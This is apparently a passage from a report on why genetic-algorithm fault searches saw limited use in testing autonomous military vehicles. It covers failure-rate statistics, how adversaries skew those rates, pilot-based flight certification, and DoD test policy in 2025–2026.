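Suppose an underwater vehicle fails half the time when a strong side current coincides with a faulty sonar, and never fails otherwise. If these conditions occur together in one mission out of 10,000, the real failure rate is 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005, or one mission in 20,000. If 80 of the search's 1,000 runs test these conditions, it will find about 40 failures, a failure rate of 4 per cent, which is 800 times the real rate.

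A search that rewards only collisions may also fail to find a common fault, such as a navigation error that makes 10 per cent of ordinary missions miss their recovery point.

Random tests give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate if their conditions occur as often as they would in service, but estimating a low rate takes a very large number of tests. When n random runs produce no failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For a thousand such runs, the limit is 0.3 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

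Haugh and colleagues treat this difficulty as a reason to use adversarial testing. They write that traditional design of experiments cannot provide statistical assurance against very rare failures in systems with an extremely large number of possible states. Testers can at least search for such failures with adversarial methods. Finding defects is a different job from estimating reliability, because an engineer can repair a weakness without knowing how often it would have caused a crash.

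To get a failure rate as well, a tester has to estimate how often the failing conditions occur in service and then make new random runs, both in those conditions and in all others. New runs are needed in the failing conditions because the genetic algorithm kept scenarios partly because they had failed. In the example, suppose that 200 new runs with the side current and the faulty sonar produce 100 failures. This confirms the failure rate of about 50 per cent in those conditions, which adds 0.005 per cent to the overall rate. Another 1,000 random runs in all other conditions produce no failures, but they only put an upper limit of about 0.3 per cent on the rate there. That limit is 60 times the contribution of the known weakness, so although the search found something to repair, it hardly narrowed the estimate of overall reliability.

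Alternatively, the tester can choose dangerous conditions more often than they occur in missions and correct for it. If the side current and the faulty sonar occur together in one mission out of 10,000 but in one test out of 10, each failure under those conditions counts as 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001 of a failure. Fifty such failures in 1,000 tests then give an estimated rate of 50 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.00005, which is correct. To make this correction, the tester must know the probability of choosing each test, which is difficult with a genetic algorithm because that probability depends on the results of all the previous tests.

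The method also requires someone to estimate the real-world probabilities. Haugh and colleagues write that testers need to know the mission well enough to do this and to dismiss impossible cases, such as a weakness that appears only in heavy rain at temperatures below −40 °C.

An enemy makes the calculation much less reliable. According to Scheidt, statistical analysis is not valid against an adversary without an accurate model of how that adversary thinks. In the example, if an enemy learns that interfering with the sonar in a side current stops half the vehicles, it will do so as often as it can. The conditions may then occur in most missions instead of one in 10,000, and the failure rate could approach 50 per cent, which could not be predicted from an average of past missions.

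None of these testers rejects genetic algorithms on statistical grounds, so the statistical objection is at most an inferred reason why they made little use of them. The objection is more persuasive for operational tests, which must judge how well a finished system performs its mission, than for developmental tests, when engineers can still fix the faults the search finds.

### Certification built around a pilot

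Naval aircraft face another obstacle, because a safety of flight clearance certifies that an aircraft can do its mission safely with a qualified pilot operating it (Costello, 2020, *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*). Engineers assess the aircraft, but a commanding officer decides whether to trust the pilot's judgement when something goes wrong. Software that replaces the pilot has to make decisions that neither process was designed to approve.

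Costello wrote that no method existed for certifying an autonomous vehicle to make those decisions. *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification* (Costello, Jewell and Xu, 2020) noted that even clearances for uncrewed aircraft required a qualified operator, who was responsible for safety. The Navy's airworthiness specialists were still at an early stage in June 2021. *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems* (Costello and Adams, 2023) describes a two-day virtual meeting that month to develop an initial strategy.

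This gap is well documented, but there is little documentation of how it affected the use of search. A tester who found 20 failures in an autonomous helicopter would have no established process for deciding how many were acceptable or how the results counted towards a clearance. That would make the search less useful to a programme manager, but engineers could still use the failures to improve the software long before anyone applied for a clearance.

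In Costello's flight tests, an autonomous system had to choose a landing place for a helicopter and land there. It could do this under controlled conditions, but not in situations that the testers had not anticipated and where a pilot would use judgement. A fault search could have looked for some of these situations in advance, if its encoding could represent them.

He instead wrote a formal specification of the pilot's decisions and checked it with mathematical analysis. In a separate simulation, he studied how errors in an aircraft's sensors affect its estimates of other aircraft's positions. He tested three sizes for each of six sensor errors and ran all 729 combinations. A genetic algorithm would have saved little time on so few combinations.

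An underwater test range tried the Range Adversarial Planning Tool in the field, and underwater vehicles do not need a flight clearance. This fits the idea that certification held back similar work on aircraft, but it is only one case, and the 1994 trial took place at a flight-test centre.

### The rules in 2025 and 2026

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023). It assigns responsibility for developing and using autonomous functions in weapons, and is partly meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. The January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

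A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to complete an update within 90 days, by 3 September. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the memorandum also requires an annual review. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update and asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that compressed testing (Gallego 2026). The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

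The more detailed rules for operational tests are in Manual 5000.101, which took effect in December 2024 with its parent, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). Tests of how well a system survives attack must include evasion (deceiving an AI system into a wrong result) and data poisoning (tampering with the data used to train or test it). But the manual does not require a program to search for the best deception, so a specialist could apparently meet the requirement by trying several by hand.

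Several other provisions in the manual would allow a genetic search or even favour one, though the manual does not require adaptive search. Testers must automate as much as possible, use simulation to explore failure states, and prioritise test cases in which a system may exceed its expected limits. They must also show how the system performs across the full range of operating conditions, which a search for failures cannot do on its own.

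The absence of genetic algorithms from the manual is weak evidence about what testers do. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, points out that manuals set out what testers must do and guidebooks explain how. Practical advice on developmental testing belongs in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

The manual also leaves out some of the systems that most need a search. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, and will not apply to reinforcement learning until test procedures for that kind of learning mature. It might therefore not cover a modern controller that learned by trial and error in a simulator, as SAMUEL's did. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which issued the manual, would have to write those procedures. Defense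 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office's staff in May 2025, which probably makes new procedures less likely soon.
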